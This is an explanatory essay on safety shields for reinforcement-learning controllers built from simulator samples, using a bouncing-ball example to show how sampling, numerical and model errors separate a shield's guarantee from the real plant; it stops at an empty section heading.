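# What a safety shield built from a simulator guarantees about the real plant

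## How is a shield built from simulator samples?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, tries actions, observes their effects and receives a numerical reward. Over many trials it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions that earns a high reward on average.

A controller can earn a high average reward and still occasionally cause a disaster. Subtracting reward for unsafe behaviour makes accidents rarer but does not rule them out. A shield is a component that, in each state, restricts the controller to actions that an earlier safety analysis has cleared. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of attaching one. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, usually from the start of training. A post-shield sits between the agent and the world and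 replaces any unsafe action with a safe one. In both cases the agent can be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify, because the safety argument depends on the shield.

The safety analysis requires a description of what each action does to the plant, which is the physical system under control, such as a car, an oil pump or a voltage converter. A simulator is a program that returns a next state for a given state and action. A method treats the simulator as a black box if it uses only these outputs and not the equations inside. Many plants are hybrid systems, whose state changes continuously for a while and then jumps, as when a switch closes or two bodies collide. Exact analysis of hybrid systems is intractable in all but simple cases, so a simpler option is to run the simulator many times.

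A group at Aalborg University in Denmark turned this idea into a working method. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, cut the state space into small boxes, simulate a short stretch of time from a few points in each box, and then solve a finite game on the result. (The first author is Astrid Horn Brorholt; the earlier papers carry the first name Asger.)

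### The bouncing ball

The group's running example is small enough to calculate by hand. A ball moves up and down above a floor, and a player with a hammer tries to keep it bouncing. The state consists of the height $p$ in metres and the velocity $v$ in metres per second, with upward velocities positive. Between events the ball is in free fall under a gravity of 9.81 m/s², so that after $t$ seconds

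$$p' = p + vt - 4.905\,t^2, \qquad v' = v - 9.81\,t.$$

When the ball hits the floor, its velocity changes sign and is multiplied by a random factor drawn uniformly between 0.85 and 0.97. The ball starts at rest, between 7 and 10 metres up.

Every 0.1 seconds, the control period, the player chooses between *hit* and *nohit*. The hammer reaches the ball only at a height of 4 metres or more, and lower down a hit has no effect. What it does higher up depends on the direction of travel:

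- A falling ball with a velocity between −4 and 0 speeds up to −4 m/s. If it is already falling faster than that, the hammer does nothing.
- A rising ball turns round, and its new velocity is a random value between $-v-4$ and $-0.9v-4$. A ball rising at 3 m/s therefore leaves the hammer at somewhere between 6.7 and 7 m/s downward.

The ball counts as dead when $p \le 0.01$ and $|v| \le 1$, and the shield must keep it out of those states forever. The learning agent also tries to hit the ball as seldom as possible. The penalty is 1 point for each hit and 1,000 for a death. Without a shield, the agent that Brorholt and colleagues trained on these penalties hit the ball about 48 times in two minutes, and its strategy was still not safe.

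The shield has to look far ahead. A bounce with factor 0.85 leaves the ball with $0.85^2$, or about 72 per cent, of its energy, and therefore of its height. A ball that falls from 7 metres without a hit may rise to only 5.06 metres after the first bounce and 3.65 metres after the second, where the hammer can no longer reach it. It will keep bouncing for a while, but it is now certain to reach a dead state. A shield that checked only whether the next state was dead would intervene long after it could prevent this.

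### Cells and the safety game

The construction starts by dividing the state space into a grid of cells, with each state in exactly one cell. For the ball, a cell width of 0.02 in both dimensions gives about 900,000 cells.

The second step is to work out which cells can follow which. A cell $C'$ is a successor of $C$ under action $a$, written $C \xrightarrow{a} C'$, if some state in $C$ can lead to some state in $C'$ after one control period under $a$. Any transition the model allows counts, however improbable it is.

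Cells, actions and successors define a two-player safety game. The controller picks an action in the current cell, and an adversary picks any of the resulting successor cells. The controller loses if the game reaches a cell that contains an unsafe state, and wins if the game never does. The adversary has more freedom than the real system, because in every round it may act as if the ball had been at any point in the cell, even when no single trajectory of the real equations could pass through all the points it chooses.

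An elimination algorithm solves the game. It starts with $\mathcal{S}_0$, the set of cells that contain only safe states. In the ball example, with cells of width 0.02, this excludes 101 cells, a thin strip along the floor. The algorithm then removes every cell in which each available action has at least one successor outside the set. These removals can leave other cells without a safe action, so it repeats the check until a complete pass removes nothing. The process stops because the grid is finite, and Könighofer and colleagues note that a backward search through the game graph can perform the elimination in time proportional to the size of the graph.

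What remains is the set $\mathcal{S}$ of safe cells, the largest set that satisfies the fixed-point equation

$$\mathcal{S} = \mathcal{S}_0 \cap \{\, C \mid \exists a\ \ \forall C' :\ C \xrightarrow{a} C' \Rightarrow C' \in \mathcal{S} \,\}.$$

In words, a cell is safe if it contains no unsafe state and has some action whose successors are all safe cells. The equation has to ask for the largest such set because the empty set also satisfies it. The shield then permits in each cell

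$$\nu(C) = \{\, a \mid \forall C' :\ C \xrightarrow{a} C' \Rightarrow C' \in \mathcal{S} \,\},$$

that is, every action whose successors are all safe. It is the most permissive safe strategy that the grid can express, and this matters for the agent, which can only optimise over the choices that the shield leaves open.

For the ball, the finished shield divides the plane of height and velocity into three zones. In most of the safe area, the agent may take either action. In a narrow band above 4 metres, it may only *hit*. A large region below these has no safe action, because from any state there the ball might run out of energy whatever the agent does.

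The formal guarantee is Theorem 1 of the 2023 paper. If $\nu$ is a safe strategy for the finite game, then the strategy that applies $\nu$ to the cell containing the current state is safe for the original model, which has infinitely many states. In *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024) spell out the short induction behind this. A state in a safe cell has at least one permitted action, and every permitted action leads to a safe cell, so the same holds in every later period. The 2024 paper also makes explicit that the run must start in a safe cell. The game checks the state only when a decision is made, so the guarantee doesn't cover what happens between decisions unless the model itself records it.

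Theorem 1 holds for any grid, however coarse, but a coarse grid may leave no safe cells. In an example from the 2024 paper, a point circles an obstacle at a constant distance and never touches it. On a grid with cells of width 1, though, some point in each cell eventually leads to a cell that has already been removed, so the elimination removes every cell. The ball also needs a fine grid, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A better choice of coordinates sometimes helps. Since the mechanical energy of the ball stays constant in free fall, Brorholt and colleagues replaced height with energy and needed only 650 cells instead of 520,000.

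### Sampling the successors

Theorem 1 requires the true successor relation, which is hard to compute because deciding whether $C \xrightarrow{a} C'$ holds means reasoning about the infinitely many states in $C$. In the master's thesis *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt (2022) tried to compute the successors of the ball's cells symbolically. This worked for free fall, but once a bounce was possible, the algebra software produced intermediate formulas hundreds of lines long and no usable answer. An exact procedure for the ball exists in principle, but its running time may be doubly exponential. For dynamics with trigonometric functions, the question is undecidable in general.

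One alternative to sampling is to compute a set that is guaranteed to contain every successor but may include extra ones. Theorem 1 still holds, because extra successors can only make the shield stricter. Brorholt and colleagues tried this with JuliaReach, a tool that computes such sets, and it took 41 hours for the ball on a grid of 3.6 million cells. Sampling took 19 minutes on the same grid.

The thesis calls the sampling approach the "barbaric" method, in reference to the late computer scientist Oded Maler. For each cell and each action it runs as follows:

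1. Place $n$ evenly spaced points along each dimension of the cell, which makes $n^k$ points in a state space of $k$ dimensions.
2. Apply the action at each point and simulate one control period.
3. Record the cell in which each run ends.

The recorded cells then replace the true successors, and the elimination proceeds as before. A random quantity can be treated as another dimension and sampled evenly too, or only its worst value can be used if that value is known. For the ball, the 2023 paper uses the bounce that loses the most energy. This choice relies on an understanding of the physics that a pure black box would not provide.

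Sampling can miss a successor cell. For example, in a grid with cells of width 0.02, one cell covers heights from 6.00 to 6.02 and velocities from 2.08 to 2.10. Under *nohit* with $n = 2$, the sample points are the four corners of this cell, and they end in four different cells. But a ball that starts at height 6.00 with velocity 2.085 arrives at height 6.15945 with velocity 1.104, which is in a fifth cell that none of the corners reached. About 1 per cent of the starting cell leads there. With $n = 3$, the samples also include the point at height 6.00 and velocity 2.09, which does land in the fifth cell.

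The simulator produced every recorded successor, but the record may be incomplete. If the missing successor is an unsafe cell and all the recorded ones are safe, the shield permits an action that it should block, and the induction behind Theorem 1 fails at that step. The theorem still holds for the game that the samples define, but that game is no longer the exact game of the model, and Brorholt and colleagues say that the resulting strategy is not necessarily safe.

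They give two reasons to expect that it usually will be. More sample points make the record more complete, and the grid gives the adversary excess freedom, which already makes the shield stricter than the model requires. There is some evidence for the first point. The team simulated one step from each of 100 million random states of the ball. With three sample points per dimension, the result fell in a recorded successor cell more than 99 per cent of the time, for all cell widths up to 1. Two minutes of play contain 1,200 decisions, so a miss rate of 1 per cent would still mean about a dozen unrecorded transitions per run. Most of them would do no harm, since a missed cell is often as safe as its neighbours. A comparison in Brorholt's thesis measures the effect on the finished shield more directly. Going from 16 to 256 sample points per cell changed the permitted actions in only 88 of 520,000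 cells. The shields also performed well in simulated trials.

### The automated version

In 2023 the sampling code still had to be written by hand for each model. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) adds the method to Uppaal, a modelling and verification tool developed at Aalborg. The user supplies a model, a safety property and a grid, and Uppaal Coshy returns a shield, which Uppaal can then use while training an agent.

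For the ball, the query divides velocity between −13 and 13 into 1,300 intervals and height between 0 and 11 into 550. The model also has separate modes for a ball in the air and a ball that has stopped, which doubles the grid to 1,430,000 cells. The cells for a stopped ball are unsafe from the outset. The user chooses the variables, and according to UPPAAL's *Syntax of Controller Synthesis*, leaving out a state variable may produce an invalid strategy.

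Automation changed how the method handles randomness, because it proved hard to detect every source of randomness in a general Uppaal model. The tool lets the simulator draw the random values instead of sampling them evenly or searching for the worst ones, and a parameter $m$ sets how many times to repeat each run. The published shield for the ball used $n = 3$ and $m = 1$, or nine runs per cell and action. These runs will almost surely not include a bounce factor of exactly 0.85. Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that the design may miss corner cases. They also say that the recorded successors are all genuine provided that the simulator is "numerically sound".

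The tool also has to handle runs that leave the grid, since a hard hit can send the ball beyond the chosen bounds. It assigns all such runs to a single extra cell, and the user decides whether that cell counts as safe. If the cell counts as unsafe, the shield also forbids hitting a ball that is already moving fast.

Synthesising the shield for the ball took 218 seconds. A table of 1.4 million entries is awkward to store on the small processors that control machines, so a second algorithm merges neighbouring cells with the same permitted actions into larger rectangles. This reduced the table to 2,972 regions without changing which actions are permitted in any state.

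## Which system is the guarantee about?

With only 2,972 regions, the ball's shield could run on a small processor beside a real hammer and a real ball. Theorem 1 does not promise that this ball will stay alive. The theorem concerns a mathematical model, and the shield comes from a program that imitates the model. Four objects are easy to confuse here:

| Object | What can follow a given cell or state under an action |
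|---|---|
| Sampled game | The cells in which the recorded runs ended |
| Exact game of the simulator | Every cell that the simulator can reach from some point in the starting cell |
| Exact solution of the simulator's equations | The states that the equations imply, free of any computing error |
| Plant | Whatever the real ball does |

Three errors separate the sampled game from the real plant. Sampling error is the difference between the sampled game and the simulator's exact game, and it consists of successors that the simulator can produce but no sampled run produced. Numerical error is the difference between the simulator's output and the exact solution of its equations. Model error is the difference between those equations and the plant, caused by wrong parameters or missing physics.

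The state from the earlier sampling example, with the ball at height 6.00 and rising at 2.085 m/s, illustrates all three errors. Without a hit, the ball's exact height after one control period is 6.15945. This is in the cell that the corner samples missed, which is a sampling error. If the simulator uses Euler's method with steps of 0.01 seconds, holding the velocity constant during each step, the ball ends at 6.16436. This numerical error is only 5 millimetres, but it puts the ball in the next cell up. The free-fall equations also introduce a model error by ignoring air resistance, which would leave a real ball slightly below 6.15945.

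Sampling can only leave successors out, while numerical and model errors can leave out true successors and add false ones at the same time. This happens, for example, when every run lands 5 millimetres too high.

Under these definitions, a programming mistake in the simulator counts as numerical error. Such mistakes occur. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues warn in their instructions for repeating the 2023 experiments that one version of Uppaal Stratego, the branch of Uppaal that trains agents, has a bug related to one of their examples.

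### What the theorem covers

Theorem 1 starts from a given Euclidean Markov decision process, a model whose states are points in a $k$-dimensional space, with a finite set of actions and a probability density over the next state for each state and action. For the ball, the density follows from the law of free fall and the rules for bounces and hits, so the theorem refers to the exact solution of the equations. The guarantee applies to the system whose next states are used in the game, and the same proof would work for the next states that a simulator computes, or for those of a real machine if anyone could list them.

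The induction behind the theorem needs only one fact about that system, which is that a permitted action in a safe cell always leads to a safe cell. Let $F(s,a)$ be the state of the plant one control period after state $s$ under action $a$, and let $[x]$ be the cell that contains $x$. The shield keeps the plant safe at every decision if the run starts in a safe cell and

$$[F(s,a)] \in \mathcal{S} \quad \text{for every } C \in \mathcal{S},\ s \in C \text{ and } a \in \nu(C).$$

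If the plant can respond in several ways, the condition must hold for each response. The construction doesn't check this condition, because the computation never uses $F$.

Uppaal Coshy has no access to the exact solution either, since it obtains successors from Uppaal's built-in simulator. Brorholt and colleagues attach the condition that the simulator be "numerically sound", which makes up for the missing exact solution. This is a substantial assumption, because Uppaal integrates differential equations step by step, and UPPAAL's *Options Menu* includes settings for the error that each step may introduce. Even if the assumption holds, it covers only numerical error and not the other two errors.

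In the abstract of their 2023 paper, Brorholt and colleagues write that "hard safety guarantees are out of reach", and they offer strong statistical evidence instead. Brorholt also concedes in an earlier master's thesis that the sampling method "lacks formal guarantees". Both remarks concern sampling error, which arises in the step from samples to the model. In the 2023 paper, the group takes the model itself as given, arguing that such models usually come from first principles.

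JuliaReach is slower than the sampling method but removes sampling error, and the 2023 paper lists the resulting shield as "safe by construction". But both methods use the same equations. If those equations don't describe the real ball correctly, the JuliaReach shield's guarantee doesn't cover that ball either.

Könighofer and colleagues write that the guarantees of a shield "are always relative to the world model". They add that if the model wrongly treats a state as harmless, the shield will not protect against reaching it. They also note that perception can fail before the shield makes any decision. A shield can keep a system out of states labelled "collision", but it cannot ensure that a vision system recognises the object in front of it. Theorem 1 likewise assumes that the shield looks up the cell the plant is really in.

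### What the tests measured

The theorem does not cover a sampled shield, so the Aalborg group tested its shields by statistical model checking, which uses many simulated runs to estimate the probability of a property, with a confidence interval. In the 2023 test, Brorholt and colleagues ran the shield for a million episodes with an agent that picked actions at random. They chose a random agent because a trained one may have learned to act safely most of the time and would then seldom test the shield. If no episode ended in a safety violation, they computed a 99 per cent confidence interval for the probability that an episode is safe.

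This test can catch sampling errors. It caught one for the ball, where it found an unsafe run with cells of width 0.02 and two sample points per dimension. With four, eight or sixteen points it found none, and the paper gives the probability of safety as at least 99.9999 per cent. The paper's other test cases include a car that follows another car, a pump that keeps the oil in a tank between two limits, and a converter that raises 10 volts to 15. For these three, the test found no unsafe run with any shield that permitted a start, and the paper's intervals for the probability of safety begin at 99.9995 per cent.

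For the converter, with cells of width 0.05, the method produced a shield that passed the test when it used two sample points per dimension, but it classified the initial state as unsafe when it used three or four. Every recorded successor is also a successor in the exact game, and additional successors can only remove safe cells, so the initial state must also be unsafe in the exact game. Theorem 1 therefore gives no shield for the converter on this grid. The method produced one with two points only because its record of successors was incomplete. That shield still passed the test, so passing is no evidence that the theorem's premise holds. It probably passed because the adversary's excess freedom had made the exact game stricter than necessary.

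The 2025 test of the ball was smaller, with 10,000 runs of 120 seconds each, and used an agent trained under the shield. By the 2023 argument, such an agent tests the shield less severely than a random one does. No run failed, and Uppaal estimated the probability of failure at between 0 and 0.00053, again with 99 per cent confidence. For comparison, Brorholt and colleagues also trained an agent without a shield or any penalty for deaths. It learned never to hit the ball, and all 10,000 of its runs ended in a death.

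### Checking the published intervals

These intervals are easy to recompute. According to UPPAAL's *Confidence Intervals*, the tool uses the Clopper-Pearson method, which works directly with the probabilities of counting successes and failures in independent runs. Let $p$ be the probability that a single run fails. The probability that $N$ independent runs all succeed is $(1-p)^N$. A 99 per cent interval leaves out 1 per cent, half of it at each end, so the upper limit is the value of $p$ at which $N$ successes in a row would have a probability of only 0.005:

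$$(1-p)^N = 0.005, \qquad p_{\max} = 1 - 0.005^{1/N} \approx \frac{5.3}{N}.$$

For 10,000 runs this gives 0.00053, as Uppaal reported. For a million runs it gives 0.0000053. Two of the four published figures do not match the calculation:

| Test without a failure | Runs | Calculated lower limit for safety | Printed lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, 2023 | 1,000,000 | 99.99947% | 99.9999% |
| Car, converter and oil pump, 2023 | 1,000,000 | 99.99947% | 99.9995% |
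| Ball with trained agent, 2025 | 10,000 | 99.947% | 99.947% (printed as a failure probability of at most 0.00053) |
| All four models, 2025 | 10,000 | 99.947% | 99.47% |

A million runs are too few to support the 2023 figure for the ball. A lower limit of 99.9999 per cent would need about 5.3 million runs without a failure. A million such runs support it with only about 63 per cent confidence, even in a one-sided calculation. Perhaps the test included more runs than the paper reports, or the figure is a mistake.

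The 2025 paper prints a figure of at least 99.47 per cent, which is what 1,000 runs would give, but its text mentions 10,000 trials, which would give 99.947 per cent. A missing 9 would explain the discrepancy. The printed statement is true either way, since a shield that is at least 99.947 per cent safe is also at least 99.47 per cent safe.

Even the correct figures are weaker than they look, because each applies to a single run of limited length. UPPAAL's *Semantics of the Statistical Queries* explains that a statistical query estimates the probability of an event within a stated bound, here 120 seconds of model time. Theorem 1, where it applies, covers play that goes on forever. If the true failure probability were at the upper limit of 0.00053, and a day of play were treated as 720 separate two-minute runs, the chance of at least one death during the day would be about 32 per cent. With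 the limit from a million runs, it would be about 0.4 per cent. The true probability may be far lower, or zero, but these tests are not enough to establish that.

A 99 per cent confidence level means that if the test were repeated many times, at most about 1 per cent of the intervals would miss the true probability. UPPAAL also warns that a long series of identical results can create false confidence that a probability is exactly 0 or 1. One failure in 10,000 runs would prove that the shield is not safe in the model, but it would raise the interval's upper limit only from 0.00053 to about 0.00074.

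### Why more runs do not help with model error

Running more tests narrows the interval, but the interval still describes how often the shield fails in the simulator. Ten thousand runs of the ball amount to two weeks of simulated play, and a million to almost four years. A billion would lower the interval's upper limit to about 0.000000005.

Suppose the real floor is softer than the model assumes and returns the ball at only 0.80 times its speed. Uppaal will still draw each bounce factor from the range between 0.85 and 0.97, so no test run will contain a bounce of 0.80. The test will produce the same interval as it would if the floor matched the model, so it cannot provide evidence about the real plant. As the number of runs grows, the interval closes in on the simulated ball's failure probability, which may be quite different from the real ball's.

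In Uppaal Coshy, one simulator supplies both the successors for the game and the runs for the test. The test can still expose a successor that the construction missed, because it visits states that are not sample points and draws new random values. It can also reveal that the user left an important variable out of the grid. The construction fixes such a variable at its initial value, but in a test run it can change. Numerical errors are harder to find this way, because a simulator that always places the ball 5 millimetres too high does so in both the construction and the test.

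A second program can help with that. For the master's thesis, Brorholt built the ball's shield in the programming language Julia, using a formula that gives the exact moment of each bounce, and tested it in a separate Uppaal model that integrates the differential equations. Before the test, Brorholt checked whether the two programs agreed. They gave the same results for the ball. For another example, a game in which a player must cover a distance before time runs out, the average cost per run was 28.9 in Julia and 27.3 in Uppaal. The Uppaal figure had a 95 per cent interval from 26.5 to 28.1, which does not include the Julia result. Brorholt still considered the results similar enough to indicate that the models behaved the same way.

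The thesis calls this step validation, a word engineers often use for a comparison with the real system, but here it means checking that two programs agree. This check can reveal coding mistakes, errors in transferring the shield from one program to the other, and perhaps numerical errors, but not a wrong bounce factor that both programs share.

Harsher tests have the same limit. Brorholt also used a "layabout" agent, which never hits the ball unless the shield forces it to, and the model of the distance game has a switch that gives every move its worst possible outcome. These are good ways to look for gaps in a shield, but the worst outcome is still the worst one that the model allows. A test can provide evidence about model error only if some of its data come from outside the shared equations. The 2023 experiments had no such data, as they need a Linux computer, Julia and Uppaal Stratego,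 but no physical device.

### Naming the system in the claim

Much of the confusion disappears once a claim names the system it applies to. *Personal Website of Astrid Horn Brorholt* describes a shield as a component that filters an agent's actions so that "the system as a whole is guaranteed to be safe". This is a one-line introduction for visitors, and the papers are more careful, but anyone reading it alone would take "the system as a whole" to include the real plant. If the shield is built from samples, the description overstates the result even for the model.

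An accurate claim for the 2025 ball would be longer:

In 10,000 simulated runs of 120 seconds each, the trained agent under this shield never let the ball stop bouncing. With 99 per cent confidence, the probability that the ball stops bouncing during a run is at most 0.00053 in this Uppaal model.

The last four words matter most because, without them, a reader could take the sentence as a claim about a real ball, even though the numbers would be the same. The claim should also name the agent, since another agent might choose permitted actions that this one avoided.

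The 2023 paper includes two industrial examples, the oil pump and the voltage converter, and concludes that the shields avoid unsafe outcomes "in the case studies". Both examples were tested using equations for the device. The simulated oil level stayed within its limits for a million episodes, but whether the oil in a real tank would do so depends on how closely the pump follows its equations.

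## What do wrong parameters and missing physics do to a shield?

The bouncing ball is a simple example of how one wrong parameter can affect a shield. In the model, the ball always leaves the floor with at least 0.85 times the speed at which it hit. The calculation below shows how far the real fraction could fall below 0.85 before no shield could work. It is not from the Aalborg papers, but it uses only their rules for the ball.

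### One wrong number

Suppose that the floor returns $b$ times the speed at every bounce, and that the ball rises through 4 metres, the lowest height at which the hammer works, at speed $v$. The player hits it there, and the hit is the weakest that the model allows, so the ball heads down at $0.9v+4$. Falling 4 metres adds $8g$ to the square of its speed, where $g$ is 9.81 m/s². The bounce multiplies the square by $b^2$, and the climb back to 4 metres takes $8g$ away again. The ball therefore returns to 4 metres at a speed $v'$ with

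$$v'^2 = b^2\left((0.9v+4)^2 + 8g\right) - 8g = b^2(0.9v+4)^2 - 8g(1-b^2).$$

Waiting does not help the player, because at any speed below about 19 m/s, a hit higher up or on the way down adds less energy than this one.

With $b = 0.85$, the ball returns at the same speed only at 2.44 and 10.10 m/s. Between these speeds it gains a little speed each round. Above 10.10 m/s it slows towards that value, and below 2.44 m/s it slows until the hammer can no longer reach it. So a player with perfect timing can keep hitting any ball that crosses 4 metres faster than 2.44 m/s, even if every hit is weak.

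As $b$ falls, the two speeds get closer until they meet at about 5.55 m/s when $b = 0.828$. Below this value, each return is slower than the last, whatever the ball's speed, so no strategy is safe against a run of weak hits and the safe set is empty. An error of 0.022 in $b$, less than 3 per cent, is enough to cause this.

Assuming perfect timing is optimistic, because the player decides only every 0.1 seconds and may hit the ball almost 0.1 seconds after it passes the 4-metre mark. If every hit comes a full 0.1 seconds late, the limit rises to 0.841. The true limit for this player lies between that value and the limit for perfect timing.

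| Bounce factor $b$ | Minimum speed at 4 m, hits on time | Minimum speed at 4 m, hits 0.1 s late |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.34 m/s | 1.38 m/s |
| 0.85 | 2.44 m/s | 4.10 m/s |
| 0.84 | 3.18 m/s | no safe speed |
| 0.83 | 4.52 m/s | no safe speed |
| 0.82 | no safe speed | no safe speed |

The damage is out of proportion to the error. The safe set shrinks for a while and then disappears, and a designer who looks only at the shield for 0.85 cannot tell how close the set is to disappearing.

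On the soft floor, with a factor of 0.80, a ball that drops from 10 metres and receives a weak hit each time it rises through 4 metres crosses that height at 6.86, 6.17, 5.49, 4.78, 3.99 and 2.93 m/s. After the sixth hit it peaks just short of 4 metres, about eight seconds after the drop, and can no longer be kept bouncing. At the first four crossings it was faster than even the stricter minimum for a floor with a factor of 0.85, so a shield built for that floor on a fine enough grid would have classed it as safe. Weak hits are only part of the problem, because hits of average strength lower the limit only to about 0.814, which is still above 0.80.

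Many real balls have a bounce factor below the limit of 0.828. Tadrist and Darbois Texier (2017), in *Open questions on the impact of an inflated ball*, launched sports balls at a rigid marble surface and filmed them at 4,000 frames per second. The mean bounce factor was 0.82 for a volleyball, 0.79 for a football, 0.78 for a basketball and 0.71 for a handball. They also list the rules of basketball, which require a value between 0.816 and 0.882, so two legal basketballs can lie on opposite sides of the limit. They add that researchers do not agree on where the energy goes during a bounce, and that no model predicts the bounce factor from the pressure in the ball. A modeller therefore has to measure the bounce factor and cannot derive it from first principles, as is possible for free fall.

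### Forces that the equations leave out

A simulator can have every parameter right and still mispredict the ball's motion if its equations leave out some of the physics. The equations for the ball ignore air resistance. For a basketball with a mass of 608 grams, a diameter of 24.3 centimetres and a drag coefficient of 0.5, which is typical of a sphere, drag at 10 m/s causes a deceleration of about 2.3 m/s², almost a quarter of gravitational acceleration. Over one control period, this shifts the ball by about a centimetre, half the width of a 0.02 cell, but changes its velocity by about 11 cells.

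Including drag on the way down and on the way up raises the limit for the bounce factor from 0.828 to about 0.94, or to 0.88 with half as much drag. If the floor's bounce factor were exactly 0.85, the simulator's shield would therefore classify a basketball as safe even though no player could be sure of saving it. Drag would hardly slow a small steel ball, and the model does not specify the ball.

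Missing physics can also show up as a wrong parameter. *Listening to the coefficient of restitution and the gravitational acceleration* describes an experiment that estimated both quantities from the sound of a ball's successive bounces. The bounce factor depended on the speed of impact, and treating it as constant gave a gravity of 9.35 m/s², almost 5 per cent too low. Someone who tunes a simulator to recorded bounces could make the same mistake without noticing, because the tuned simulator would fit the recordings. At $b = 0.85$, the lower gravity reduces the minimum speed from 2.44 to 2.13 m/s, so the shield would accept some balls that real gravity will bring down.

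### Delay and hidden state

Sensors, computers and motors all take time, so the shield looks up the permitted actions for a state that the ball has left by the time the action takes effect. If 50 milliseconds pass between the measurement and the action, at 10 m/s the ball travels half a metre, or 25 cells of width 0.02, and its velocity also changes by about 25 cells.

If the delay falls between the decision to hit and the hit itself, late hits come even later. Adding 50 milliseconds to a full control period raises the lower limit for the bounce factor from 0.841 to 0.847, and adding about 70 milliseconds would use up the remaining margin at 0.85. A player who knows about the delay can swing early, but a shield built from a simulator without the delay never requires an early swing.

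Delays of this order are common:

- *Booster Gym* (2025) reports 9 to 12 milliseconds between a command and the first movement of a humanoid robot's joint.
- *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (2026) uses a delay of about 35 milliseconds from perception to action, in line with measurements on the drone.
- Liu and Thapa Magar (2026), in *When Delay Meets Drift*, report 221 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card for one computation of π0.5, a large model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements.

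Unlike a wrong parameter, a delay makes the ball's response depend on commands that are still on their way to the hammer. With a wrong bounce factor, the real ball still responds to each state and action in a definite way, so someone could measure that response and correct the simulator. With a delay, two balls can have the same height and velocity under the same action, yet diverge within milliseconds because a blow is already on its way to one of them. The shield has one table entry for both, and correcting a parameter cannot fix it because the plant's next state is no longer a function of what the shield observes. The entry can be right for both balls only if it allows for every command that may be pending.

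The same reasoning applies to anything that affects the plant but that the shield's sensors don't detect. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) gives a short proof for filters that allow or refuse actions based on a learned, compressed description of camera images. If two situations have the same description, the filter must either allow an action in both or refuse it in both. If the action is safe in only one of them, either choice is wrong for one situation. Refusing the action in both avoids the danger but also rules out a safe action. A better description can restore details lost in compression, but not details the camera never captured.

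*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) accounts for delay by adding the pending actions to the state of the game. The shield permits an action only if it is safe for every state that the plant may have reached since the last observation. A direct construction makes the game grow exponentially with the delay, so the paper's algorithm increases the delay one step at a time and discards states that are already lost at a shorter delay. In a driving example with half-second steps, computing the shield took 13 seconds for a delay of one step and 167 seconds for three. A longer delay also makes the shield stricter. In a small grid test where a robot collected treasure while avoiding a child, the robot's average score fell from 42.5 with no delay to 26.8 with a delay of three steps. The guarantee holds up to the longest delay that the designer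 assumed.

Even a shield that accounts for delay cannot change commands already sent. It therefore cannot affect the plant during the initial delay, and *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) explicitly requires the plant to stay safe under those commands until the delay has passed.

A filter can sometimes handle a delay missing from its model by predicting further ahead. Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel (2025), in *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays*, simulated a moving mass whose inputs arrived one step late. For a target within reach, the mass stayed within its position and speed limits when the filter's prediction horizon was longer than the delay. The designer still needs an upper bound on the delay to choose the horizon, and this simulation covered only one linear system.

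Hidden variables can bias a simulator built from recorded data. Suppose experienced players can see when the floor is wet and soft, and hit more often when it is, but the log records only height, velocity and action. Most of the recorded periods without a hit will then come from a dry floor, so the log makes *nohit* look safer than it is. More data from the same players wouldn't remove this bias. *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* (Jing and Nakahira, 2025) describes how such logged probabilities differ from those that apply when a controller without access to the hidden variables takes over. In the paper's simulations, safety guarantees failed when a method treated the logged statistics as the real dynamics.

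Errors can also do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. Liu and Thapa Magar ran 4,000 simulated episodes in which π0.5 controlled a robot arm, and counted an episode as unsafe if the arm knocked an object that was not part of the task more than 2 centimetres or pressed too hard on something. With the camera in its usual position, a delay of 400 milliseconds raised the share of unsafe episodes from 4.5 to 8 per cent. With the camera turned by 60 degrees, the same delay raised it from 21.5 to 58.5 per cent. They suggest that each disturbance uses up part of a shared safety margin, and that harm starts only when the margin is gone.

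The ball behaves the same way. A player can save it on a floor of 0.84 if the hits are on time, or on a floor of 0.85 if they are late, but not on a floor of 0.84 if they are late, so checking one error at a time would miss the failure.

### Settings that act as model errors

Some model errors come from how a user sets up the tool, even when the equations are right. Uppaal Coshy resets every variable the user left out of the grid to its initial value before each simulated period. This does no harm in the ball model, because the omitted variables are the player's mode, a cost counter and a clock that is always zero when the player acts. As a rule of thumb, Brorholt and colleagues suggest leaving out a variable only if it has the same value at every decision or just tracks performance.

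For example, consumption in the oil pump model follows a pattern that repeats every 20 seconds. If a user left the position in the cycle out of the grid, Coshy would simulate every control period from the start of the pattern. The resulting shield would suit a machine that always draws oil at its initial rate. The simulator would still compute the pattern correctly, but the position in the cycle would be a state hidden from the shield, like a pending command.

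The timing of decisions is part of the model too. When Brorholt and colleagues let the time between the player's decisions vary between 0.05 and 0.1 seconds, Coshy produced a slightly different shield. A shield computed for fixed periods therefore doesn't quite match a controller that sometimes acts late because its processor is busy.

Another setting decides whether the extra cell for runs that leave the grid counts as safe. By default, Coshy stops with an error when a run leaves the grid. It can also decide by sampling states outside the grid. Every transition from the extra cell leads back to it, so counting the cell as safe assumes that a plant that leaves the grid will be safe forever. Brorholt and colleagues count it as safe for the ball shield they later test.

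A real ball comes back to the grid, and in this case the claim can pass a check. A ball that leaves the grid by falling faster than 13 m/s, and keeps 85% of its speed when it bounces, still rises through 4 metres at about 6.6 m/s or more. That is well above the minimum, even for late hits. But the check relies on knowledge of the ball, and Coshy does not perform it. With a car that exceeds the highest speed on the grid, the same option could hide a collision.

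Automatic sampling can err in the opposite direction. For the ball, it includes impossible states, such as a ball that has stopped at a height of 22 metres with a velocity of 26 m/s. Because that state counts as unsafe, the whole region outside the grid does too.

### Widening the range

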